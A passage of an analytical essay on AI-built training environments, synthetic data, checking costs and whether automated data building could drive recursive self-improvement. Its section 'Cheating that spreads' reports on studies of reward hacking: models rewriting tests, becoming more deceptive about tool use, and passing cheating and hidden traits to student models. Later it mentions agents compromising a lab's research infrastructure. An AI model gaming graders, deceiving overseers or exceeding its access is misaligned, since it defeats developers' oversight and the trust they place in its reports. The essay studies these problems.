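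Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. A model's error can stay bounded and still stop falling as the developer adds data.

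The simplest versions of the theory also assume that nobody filters the output or adds new information, but developers who rewrite web pages usually do both. The risk is greater when a model trains mainly on content it generated from scratch, as with SPADE when it had no outside documents.

### Cheating that spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking learned in the company's production coding environments led to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open environment, with four or five training runs for each setting.

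The effect can be easy to miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive about its use of tools as training continued, while a normally trained version became less deceptive.

It is also unclear whether every false pass carries this risk. Zhang points out that a program with an unnoticed bug can be an honest attempt, unlike one that rewrites its own tests. If the spread depends on the model learning that it is cheating, ordinary gaps in a test suite may cause less harm than obvious loopholes, but Zhang's experiment did not test this.

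One countermeasure is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. The aim is for the model to link the behaviour to that instruction, so that it doesn't become more willing to break rules in general. In *Shallow Beliefs*, this reduced misalignment, as did training in more robust environments. Training the model on synthetic documents meant to have the same effect failed, even though tests suggested the model had accepted the documents' claims.

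Inoculation prompting has limits too. Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakens it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment that reappears in particular contexts. A model that behaves well in ordinary tests may therefore misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

Cheating can also pass from a teacher model to a student through training examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), six models learned from demonstrations, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later RL, and their true performance collapsed. Without the demonstrations, two of eight models learned to cheat, so the demonstrations may have affected how severe the cheating became more than how often it arose. Removing the examples that contained cheating prevented the inherited cheating.

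Filtering is harder when the examples look harmless. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model, as they may when a company uses one model to write data for its successor. Anthropic notes that inoculation prompting can prevent such transfer, but there is little evidence on whether it works for larger models and more serious traits.

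### What checking costs

Some faults are easy to prevent. Liu and colleagues found cheating in 19 of 60 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro when the model could use the internet and read the repository's later history. When they removed both, they found none. Gupta and Joshi cite another project in which more secure graders reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the agents' success rate.

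Finding subtler faults takes people. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend a total of 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, and they fixed or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. That averages about 33 minutes for each of the 731 tasks, or $55 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. Rajan's AI attacker still found a way to cheat on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Automated checks cost much less. Rajan's tests of patches from the first training set cost about 5 cents each in model fees.

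A developer has to include these costs in any compute multiplier:

net multiplier = measured multiplier ÷ (1 + checking cost ÷ training cost)

If strengthening the tests in *Arctic-SWE* had taken a quarter as much compute as the training run, the multiplier of 1.75 would fall to 1.4. If it had taken three quarters as much, there would be no saving. Reusing the tests in five equal runs would spread the 25% across them and give a multiplier of 1.67. Checking tasks that are later rejected also takes compute. Liu and colleagues kept only 7,500 of 21,099 candidates in their first selection, so they checked almost three for each one they kept.

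Spending $55 of an engineer's time to check a task is a modest expense if the task sells for $1,000, but it is about 900 times the 6 cents it cost to generate one of EnvScaler's tasks. Tasks like these stay cheap only if AI also does most of the checking.

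## Whether AI-built environments make progress feed on itself

Even after the cost of checking, AI-built tasks can save a developer compute. They would matter much more if the savings compounded, with a better model building better environments and those environments training a still better model. Progress could then keep speeding up without more hardware, a pattern that forecasters call a *software intelligence explosion*. For environments to drive one, all of the following have to hold:

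- AI systems can build good environments with little human help.
- Training in those environments makes a model more capable at the same compute.
- More capable models build better environments.
- The gains don't shrink too quickly as the easy improvements run out.
- The supply of chips for training and experiments doesn't set the pace.

If one of these fails, AI-built environments can still be valuable, but they give a one-off gain or a faster steady rate of progress instead of a rate that keeps rising.

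### Whether better models build better environments

AI already builds most public coding tasks, though many of them have weak tests. It does much worse on less structured work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) is a November 2026 capability update from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is close to designing an environment from scratch, because an evaluation is a set of tasks with graders. It's probably harder, because a new evaluation has to measure something that existing ones miss, while practice tasks only have to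 help a model learn.

Office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is consistent with Foody's view that lawyers and accountants still have to write the rubrics for their fields.

There is better evidence that good environments raise capability at fixed compute. In *RLVE*, new environments further improved a model that had almost stopped improving, and in *Arctic-SWE*, stronger tests saved training steps. But both experiments used very small models, and people wrote the *RLVE* environments. The size of the gain from AI-built environments in a leading model is therefore an assumption.

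Whether stronger models build better environments is the least tested link in the feedback loop. A direct test would change only the model that builds the environments, keep the learner, pipeline and training compute the same, and measure how much the learner improves. Researchers have done this for rewritten web text and found that very large rewriters were no better than much smaller ones. In SPADE, environments from GPT-5.5 helped the learner less than those from a far weaker designer that adapted to the learner. The builder's skill may matter more for creating a mock company than for paraphrasing text, but experiments so far haven't shown this.

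The closest controlled evidence concerns research engineering in general. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. This suggests that a better model can speed up the kind of engineering that goes into an environment, but the pilot covered only one task, with a clear score, and provides little evidence about the quality of what people build.

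### How quickly the gains shrink

A simple growth model shows why the size of the returns matters. Let efficiency be the factor by which software multiplies training compute, and suppose that it depends on all the research effort so far:

efficiency = (cumulative effort)^r

The exponent r is the *returns to research effort*. If cumulative effort doubles, efficiency doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But there is also twice as much AI labour to supply it. Therefore

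time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 59 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 20 months |

If this value is above 1, AI labour grows faster than the problems get harder, so progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the loop still helps, but each round takes longer than the last.

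Taken literally, the model gives the absurd result that efficiency becomes infinite after about 29 months if r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and no number of AI researchers can finish a month-long training run in a day. The model is useful for showing whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not for predicting dates.

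The link between efficiency and AI labour is also an assumption. A dataset that halves the compute needed to train a model doesn't, by itself, let a company run twice as many copies of that model. The company could use the saved compute to train a more capable model, but nobody has a good measure of how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains that estimates of r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning fall both above and below 1. The data behind these estimates are poor. Economists have used the number of published papers to measure effort, which misses ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, work on images produced the residual connection, a shortcut that makes deep networks easier to train, and language models later adopted it.

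Ho describes two corrections, one that would raise r and one that would lower it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that the estimates assume software progress of only 3× a year. At Ho's own guess of 10×, the same research effort would have produced far more, and r would be higher. But some of that progress may have come from chips. Suppose measured efficiency rose eightfold while cumulative effort doubled, which gives an r of 3. If a factor of 4 came from running an old idea, such as the Transformer, at a larger scale, then research contributed only a factor of 2, and r is 1.

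None of these estimates measures the building of environments separately. Experiments with growing collections, such as *Agent-World*, suggest diminishing returns. Tasks also stop being useful as the learner improves. If a developer has 100,000 useful tasks and the learner outgrows half of them in a year, the first 50,000 new ones only replace those. The formula for r assumes that all past effort keeps its value, which is more realistic for an algorithm than for a set of practice problems.

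### If only data building gets faster

The growth model has AI doing all the research. For the near future it makes more sense to ask what happens if AI speeds up one part. Suppose that building data and environments accounts for 30% of progress and becomes three times faster, while everything else continues at its old pace. If the contributions simply add up, then

total speed = 0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6

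If instead the steps have to follow one another, 30% of the time goes into data building and the rest of the work waits for it. Then

total speed = 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3) = 1.25

The 30% and the threefold speed-up are illustrations, since no laboratory has published either number. The two formulas differ more as data building gets faster. At ten times the speed, the first gives 3.7× and the second 1.37×. Even if environments appeared instantly, the second would give only 1.43×, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before.

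Real research lies somewhere in between. One team can improve an optimiser while another builds environments, so their contributions partly add up. But someone has to train a model on the new environments, then see what it still can't do, and only then decide what to build next. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of how those researchers use AI.

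Even the additive figure holds only if tripling the number of environments triples the progress they bring. If the benefit grows only with the square root of the number of environments, data building contributes 1.73 times as much as before, and the total rises to 1.22×.

The same split affects whether a loop confined to data could keep accelerating. If data work supplies 30% of the growth in efficiency, its own exponent in the growth model is about 0.3r. AI labour in data building alone would then produce an explosion only if 0.3r exceeded 1, which requires an r above about 3.3. A larger data share lowers that threshold. In the September 2026 experiment with seven recipes and seven corpora, better data saved 12.0× and better recipes 3.7×, which puts data's share at about 65% on a logarithmic scale and the threshold at an r of about 1.5. But that experiment measured the selection of web text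 in very small models, and the share for environments could be quite different.

### Whether chips set the pace

Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI labour grows and the number of chips doesn't, each AI researcher has less compute for experiments. A common way to represent this is

research output = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

The weights come from a guess that about two thirds of a laboratory's research money goes to compute. With these weights and a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much AI labour yields only 2.2 times as much research. In the growth model, the effective exponent falls to a third of r, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3.

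Rough figures for OpenAI show how demanding that is. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. With these weights, its research input grew about 3.2× a year. If software improved 3× a year, r is about 0.96, and with fixed chips the effective value is 0.32. If software improved 10× a year, r is about 2.0 and the effective value is 0.67, which is still below 1. Each doubling would then take about 1.4 times as long as the last.

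This calculation could be too optimistic, because the formula lets labour partly make up for missing chips. If experiments can't run without those chips, extra labour is worth even less than the formula implies. The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because AI researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, which would make compute less important than past budgets suggest.

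OpenAI's chip allocations in the summer of 2026 are direct evidence that chips were scarce there. In August the company tightened security around its Astra model, and over the following week the chips allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI also says that compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as others recede. It reports that each researcher ran more experiments in 2026, but its stock of chips was growing too, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

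The same episode showed that a loop that depends on running agents in environments is also limited by how fast the company can run them safely. On July 20, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs training containers, and RL compute fell sharply while teams moved to a more secure system.

Ho thinks data could be a way around the shortage of chips. His case for a compute bottleneck rests on algorithms whose benefits appear mainly in large training runs. The benefits of data may not depend on scale in this way, and he raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion "just by building better RL environments". Capabilities improved over the last year without much growth in training compute, which offers some support for this idea. Ho considers better data a more likely explanation for the improvement than algorithms that depend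 on scale. But he allows that data's benefits may also depend on scale, and on balance he expects compute bottlenecks to be strong. He still gives about a 15% chance to software progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year.

Environments cost much more to test than to write. A generated task can cost a few cents, but finding out whether it suits the learner takes dozens of attempts, and finding out whether a whole collection improves the learner takes a training run. At the $7.50 per attempt implied by Mechanize's estimate, 16 attempts at each of a million candidate tasks would cost $120 million. Data can increase what a developer gets from each chip, as it did in *RLVE*, but the developer still needs chips to find out which data does this.

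Each turn of the loop also includes a training run, because a better model must be trained before it can improve the next set of environments. Making environments cheaper to build doesn't remove this delay. Smaller updates between major releases would shorten the cycle, but each would bring a smaller improvement.

### Greenblatt's case for a steady trend

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued against expecting better environments to cause a jump in AI progress, mainly because the existing trend already includes such improvements. Each advance feels like a breakthrough to people inside the company, but many such advances together produce a steady trend.

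He adds that a company has to take people off other work to focus on environments. If a team could have gained 1.5× by improving the training algorithm and instead gains 1.8× from environments, moving the team adds only 1.2×, the ratio of the two gains. Companies had been shifting effort in this way for years, and those shifts contributed to the trend too.

Greenblatt accepts that a breakthrough can break a trend. He counts perhaps two large cases in about 20 years, deep learning at scale and generative pretraining. He sees no particular reason to expect the next one to be in environments.

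Greenblatt also doesn't expect AI to suddenly become able to build environments. Before a model can build excellent environments alone, it can help people build mediocre ones, so the effect should grow gradually. Developments since then mostly fit this view. Agents now build repair tasks almost unaided, but for legal tasks they mainly help with the supporting documents. One reader objected that automated construction looked like a plausible route to self-improvement and deserved more weight, though Greenblatt had already acknowledged that possibility in the essay.

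His other reason for caution is that methods for making data are less likely than other advances to remain useful for models several years later. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason, judging by the pipelines, is that a system that turns small bug fixes into tasks is of little use for a model that needs to practise running a month-long project, whereas a better optimiser may work for both kinds of training. If so, developers must keep finding new ways to make good data, and past effort adds less to future efficiency than the growth model assumes.

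The trend has been less steady than Greenblatt expected by default. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration with the first reasoning models in 2024, and METR's later work at Anthropic indicates another since October 2025. Greenblatt's argument about environments could still be right, because neither result shows that environments caused the change. But anyone who extrapolates a straight-line trend now has to say which period it is based on.

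### Does it matter that the data is expensive?

Beren Millidge instead took the role of data as a reason to move slightly towards longer timelines. Laboratories now pay experts to demonstrate their work and to build practice tasks for every skill. He compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to write rules for a computer to follow. If models need so much tailored practice, he argued, they still lack people's general ability to learn. He thought that covering every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and was unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

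Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied with the opposite hypothesis. A company could identify a valuable skill that its model lacks, build data and environments for it, include them in the next training run, and repeat. He thought that such a pipeline might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if its models remained much less efficient learners than people. He then gave three reasons why it could go faster:

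- Models already improve at some things they never practised. With enough varied training, each new skill might need less and less of its own data.
- AI is starting to automate the pipeline itself, so a company could treat the whole pipeline as a system that learns quickly.
- Faster AI research could discover a better way of training models within a few years, even if the current approach falls short.

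Kokotajlo didn't claim to know which hypothesis was closer to the truth, and wished for numbers, such as the cost of giving every major job the attention that mathematics and coding receive. Current prices allow a crude estimate. Suppose each of 800 occupations needs 25,000 tasks, about the number of GitHub tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. At $1,000 per task, the total is $20 billion, close to OpenAI's projected research compute budget for 2026. If AI builds each task for $1 and an engineer's check of each one costs $55, the total falls to about $1.1 billion. Leading laboratories have certainly used more than 25,000 tasks for coding, so the real figure could be many times higher, but cost alone doesn't seem to rule the project out.

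A harder question for the pipeline is whether models that can do individual tasks can do whole jobs. Another reader replied to Kokotajlo that a project is more than a set of tasks, because someone has to decide what to do, notice that a plan has failed and keep the parts consistent. Current models' weakness at open-ended work supports that objection. The pipeline could also transform much of the economy without an explosion, while progress continued at a constant rate. Progress would feed on itself only if the pipeline were automated and stronger models were better at building environments.

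### The 24-hour forecast

Greenblatt also roughly forecast when AI could build good environments mostly on its own, with people only making suggestions. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so a model would have to complete tasks that take a person 24 hours (three working days) at least 80% of the time. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028.

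A model's *time horizon*, a measure from METR, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

The horizon has to double almost six times to get from 25 minutes to 24 hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for METR's measure at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

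| Doubling time | When the 80% horizon reaches 24 hours, starting from GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 135 days | October 2027 |
| 185 days | July 2028 |
| 210 days | December 2028 |

His three years therefore correspond to the pace of 2024, which was slower than the pace he had just measured.

Since then, progress has been faster. METR estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 1 hour 10 minutes, nearly three times that of GPT-5, released six months earlier. That is a doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach about six and a half hours by December 2026 and 24 hours in the summer of 2027, a year before Greenblatt's date.

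This projection depends on two imprecise measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR explains why precise measurement is difficult. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved nearly all the existing tasks, and there were too few very long tasks to distinguish a good model from an excellent one. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

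Later models were even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. The results were consistent with the existing trend. But METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended task, it had made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

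Those mistakes matter for the forecast because writing a grader is mostly choosing what to measure. A model might complete 24-hour programming tasks in 2027 and still write environments that reward the wrong thing. Greenblatt marked his estimate of a few days with question marks and expected the required ability to depend on the environment. AI could build environments for repair tasks with existing fixes before it reached a 24-hour horizon, but a 24-hour horizon on software may not be enough to build them for legal work.

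### How much agents do at the laboratories

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them with no one stepping in. The tasks are grouped by how long a person would need, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

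| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models explain only part of this rise, and nobody knows how much, because researchers also changed what they delegated. The average also combines tasks with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models.

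A 46% success rate is useful when a person can step in, but much less so when a process has to run by itself. If building an environment took five steps of two to four hours each, with independent chances of success, an agent that succeeded at 46% of such steps would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time. At 79% per step, the figure would be 31%. OpenAI's September account reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

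The agents are also expensive. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The October rate comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If customers pay three times what the computing costs, as Greenblatt thought possible, the cost to OpenAI is nearer $200,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day. The chips that run the agents could otherwise train models or serve customers, so AI labour uses the same scarce resource as the experiments it is meant to speed up.

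Researchers seem to think the expense is worthwhile. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If they meant that the smaller team with agents would get as much done as the full team without them, agents raise each remaining person's output by about two thirds. They were less enthusiastic in interviews, where they complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

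Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate. The estimate also uses a different measure from OpenAI's success rates, so the two can't be compared directly.

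### From busy agents to faster progress

More agent activity does not necessarily mean faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people, and examined internal data on benchmarks, chips and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

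This conclusion is based on an estimate of 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1× to 2.9×, and that METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3× or 3×. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4×. Anthropic's older results may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

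METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR based this estimate on judgement, with no comparison group working without AI. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

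If METR is right, AI assistance adds about 0.7× the old pace. Data building could supply all of that only under favourable assumptions. With a 30% share and contributions that add up, it would have to go 3.4 times faster. If the steps have to follow one another, speeding up data building alone would not be enough, because the overall pace couldn't exceed 1.43× the old one. AI is therefore probably speeding up several kinds of research, and the environments may be a small part of the effect.

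Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, meaning that AI systems would improve themselves with little human help. He stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but a company may not see a bottleneck until it reaches one, and Anthropic was still adding chips throughout the period.

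A pace of 1.9× is also a single higher rate. In the growth model, when r is below 1, progress can speed up greatly when AI labour first arrives, but each later doubling takes longer. To distinguish this from an explosion using Tadepalli's test, METR would need to repeat the measurement and account for growth in chips and staff. To measure how much environments contribute, a laboratory would also need to train otherwise identical models, some on environments built with this year's AI and others on environments built with last year's.

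## Which skills lack data that AI could build by itself

AI can build practice tasks for repairing code or using an online shop, because a program can run the whole task and check the result. Other skills leave few records, and success at them can be seen only in the outside world, such as when a salesperson wins a customer or a drug helps a patient. If models have to practise such skills and AI can't build the practice tasks, models could remain weak at much of the world's work even if AI research is fully automated.

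Following the researcher Herbie Bradley, Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- *Quantity*: the developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty.
- *Quality*: the developer needs better examples of the same skills, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
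- *Coverage*: the developer needs data on skills missing from its collection. It may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets, for example, but no record of how anyone built one.

AI already produces large amounts of training data for coding. Producing data for skills that existing data doesn't cover looks harder, but a finished product can sometimes substitute for a record of how it was made. For example, a model could try many times to build a spreadsheet while a grader compares each attempt with a banker's version. This works only if the developer has a version to compare against or another way to recognise success.

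### Tom Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that fully automated AI research would not quickly produce superhuman ability in every field. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, published the essay in May 2026. He reasons from four premises:

1. Most skills come only with practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have no data that a model could practise on.
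3. Better *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn more from each example, is no use where there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't supply the examples. Automated researchers can't judge success at work they don't yet understand, and markets reveal what people want only when people use a product.

He concludes that models will learn most work only by doing it throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks an AI system that improved itself in an isolated data centre would get better at its own tests and not much else.

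### Practice, and the records it needs

Coding fits the first premise well, since models have practised it more than almost anything else and it is among their best skills. Reed also notes that models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but are far from able to practise law. He cites the environment builder Mechanize, which describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes one failure in a leading model.

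Board games are a harder test. AlphaZero needed practice at each game, but newer models can do well at games they have never seen. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, every leading model it tested scored below 1%. The magazine R&D World reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and averaged about half as many per level. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model has become more efficient at learning to solve unfamiliar environments.

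The result shows that a model can learn a new task from less experience than a person needs, at least when the task responds immediately to every move. It doesn't show that practice is unnecessary, because Astra gained experience of each game while playing it, and OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games.

People also manage some jobs without much practice at the whole job. A first-time founder has never run a company, and a drug designer may see only a few drugs reach patients in a career. Both rely on related experience. If models can do the same, they need practice in related skills rather than in every job, and the first premise becomes a claim about how far skills carry over.

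Reed's second premise rests on the observation that, for most occupations, the internet has plenty of writing about the work but few records of the work itself. Coding is an exception because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. He writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B", a later round of investment in a startup. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in models' coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

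His own board-game example is less convincing, because AI could build the data for it. He says Claude writes good advice about the card game Dominion but plays it poorly because its training favoured advice that looks good over strategies that win. But a programmer can write down the rules, and a model could then play millions of games against itself.

The claim that data is lacking is much stronger for running a company. Emails, accounts and minutes exist, but firms keep them private, and nobody can rerun a firm's history with a different decision. Drug design is an intermediate case, because chemists have published many measurements of molecules but few candidate drugs have gone through trials in people.

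### Learning from very little

The third premise is correct as arithmetic, since any multiple of zero is zero, but few skills have no relevant data at all. Suppose a model needs a million recorded negotiations to learn what a person learns from ten, and a developer can get a hundred. Today's model would learn almost nothing from them, but a model as efficient as a person would have ten times what it needed. Forethought estimates that language models learn from between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, so the possible gain is very large.

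Reed doubts that such gains will come easily. He points out that Anson Ho and Beren Millidge credit much of the past improvement in efficiency to better data rather than better learning methods. Forethought is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, but expects automated research to improve it, since people show that greater sample efficiency is possible.

Even a perfect learner has to wait for some data. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, AI might need to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Both sides of the debate mostly agree about these delays, but they disagree about work such as management, where a person can learn a lot in a few months.

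### Judging success from the inside

Reed supports the first half of his fourth premise with evidence from coding, the field where checking is easiest. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes.

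METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests. They refused some changes over style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

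Reed takes this to mean that developers can raise test scores without raising the share of changes that maintainers accept. METR's results don't support that conclusion, because acceptance also rose as models improved. Acceptance may have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was uncertain and shrank to 4 points when METR counted only the leading models. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The models had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human programmers usually do, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

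The gap still matters for data that AI builds itself. If tests miss half of what maintainers object to in coding, a grader for management or sales could miss more. A developer can pay maintainers to review changes and train a grader on their verdicts, but the information then comes from people rather than from AI.

More recently, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. Most of the feedback he saw was negative. This is one commentator's impression, but it matches what Reed would expect from a model that had learned to satisfy graders instead of users.

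### What only a market can reveal

The other half of the premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and, as Reed notes, from Ludwig von Mises before him. Millions of people show through their choices which products are worth having. Reed argues that no laboratory can simulate those choices in advance, because the information doesn't exist until people make them.

Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy with a document and discussion threads, and his plan is useless within five minutes of play. But his preparation was all theory, whereas a model could play thousands of complete games against copies of itself before meeting him. It would still have to learn how people bargain and hold grudges, which copies of a model may do differently, but it would be much better prepared than he was.

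The argument is strongest for running a company. A language model playing the customer can only reflect what it has already learned about customers. If it wrongly predicts that people will pay extra for faster delivery, an AI manager trained against it will learn the same mistake. But much of a manager's work, such as scheduling or reading accounts, doesn't depend on unknown preferences. When the work does depend on them, a company can try a product on a few hundred customers before selling it to everyone.

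Whether a drug works depends less on markets. The missing information is about the body and comes from experiments. Reed's conclusion can still hold, since a simulation that omits an unknown side effect won't teach a model to avoid it. In coding, AI companies are their own customers, as Reed acknowledges, so they can collect real feedback without waiting for anyone else.

### Skills and the methods that learn them

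Forethought's September 2026 reply distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, yet people can use it to study string theory.

AI researchers in a data centre could use digital tasks to develop a more efficient way of learning, test it on very different digital tasks and a few real-world ones, and keep the versions that also work there. For example, they might develop it on mathematics and code, then test it on specialist accounting software and government IT systems. The resulting system would only need to be able to learn a job such as running a hospital from about as much experience as a person gets, without knowing how to do it beforehand.

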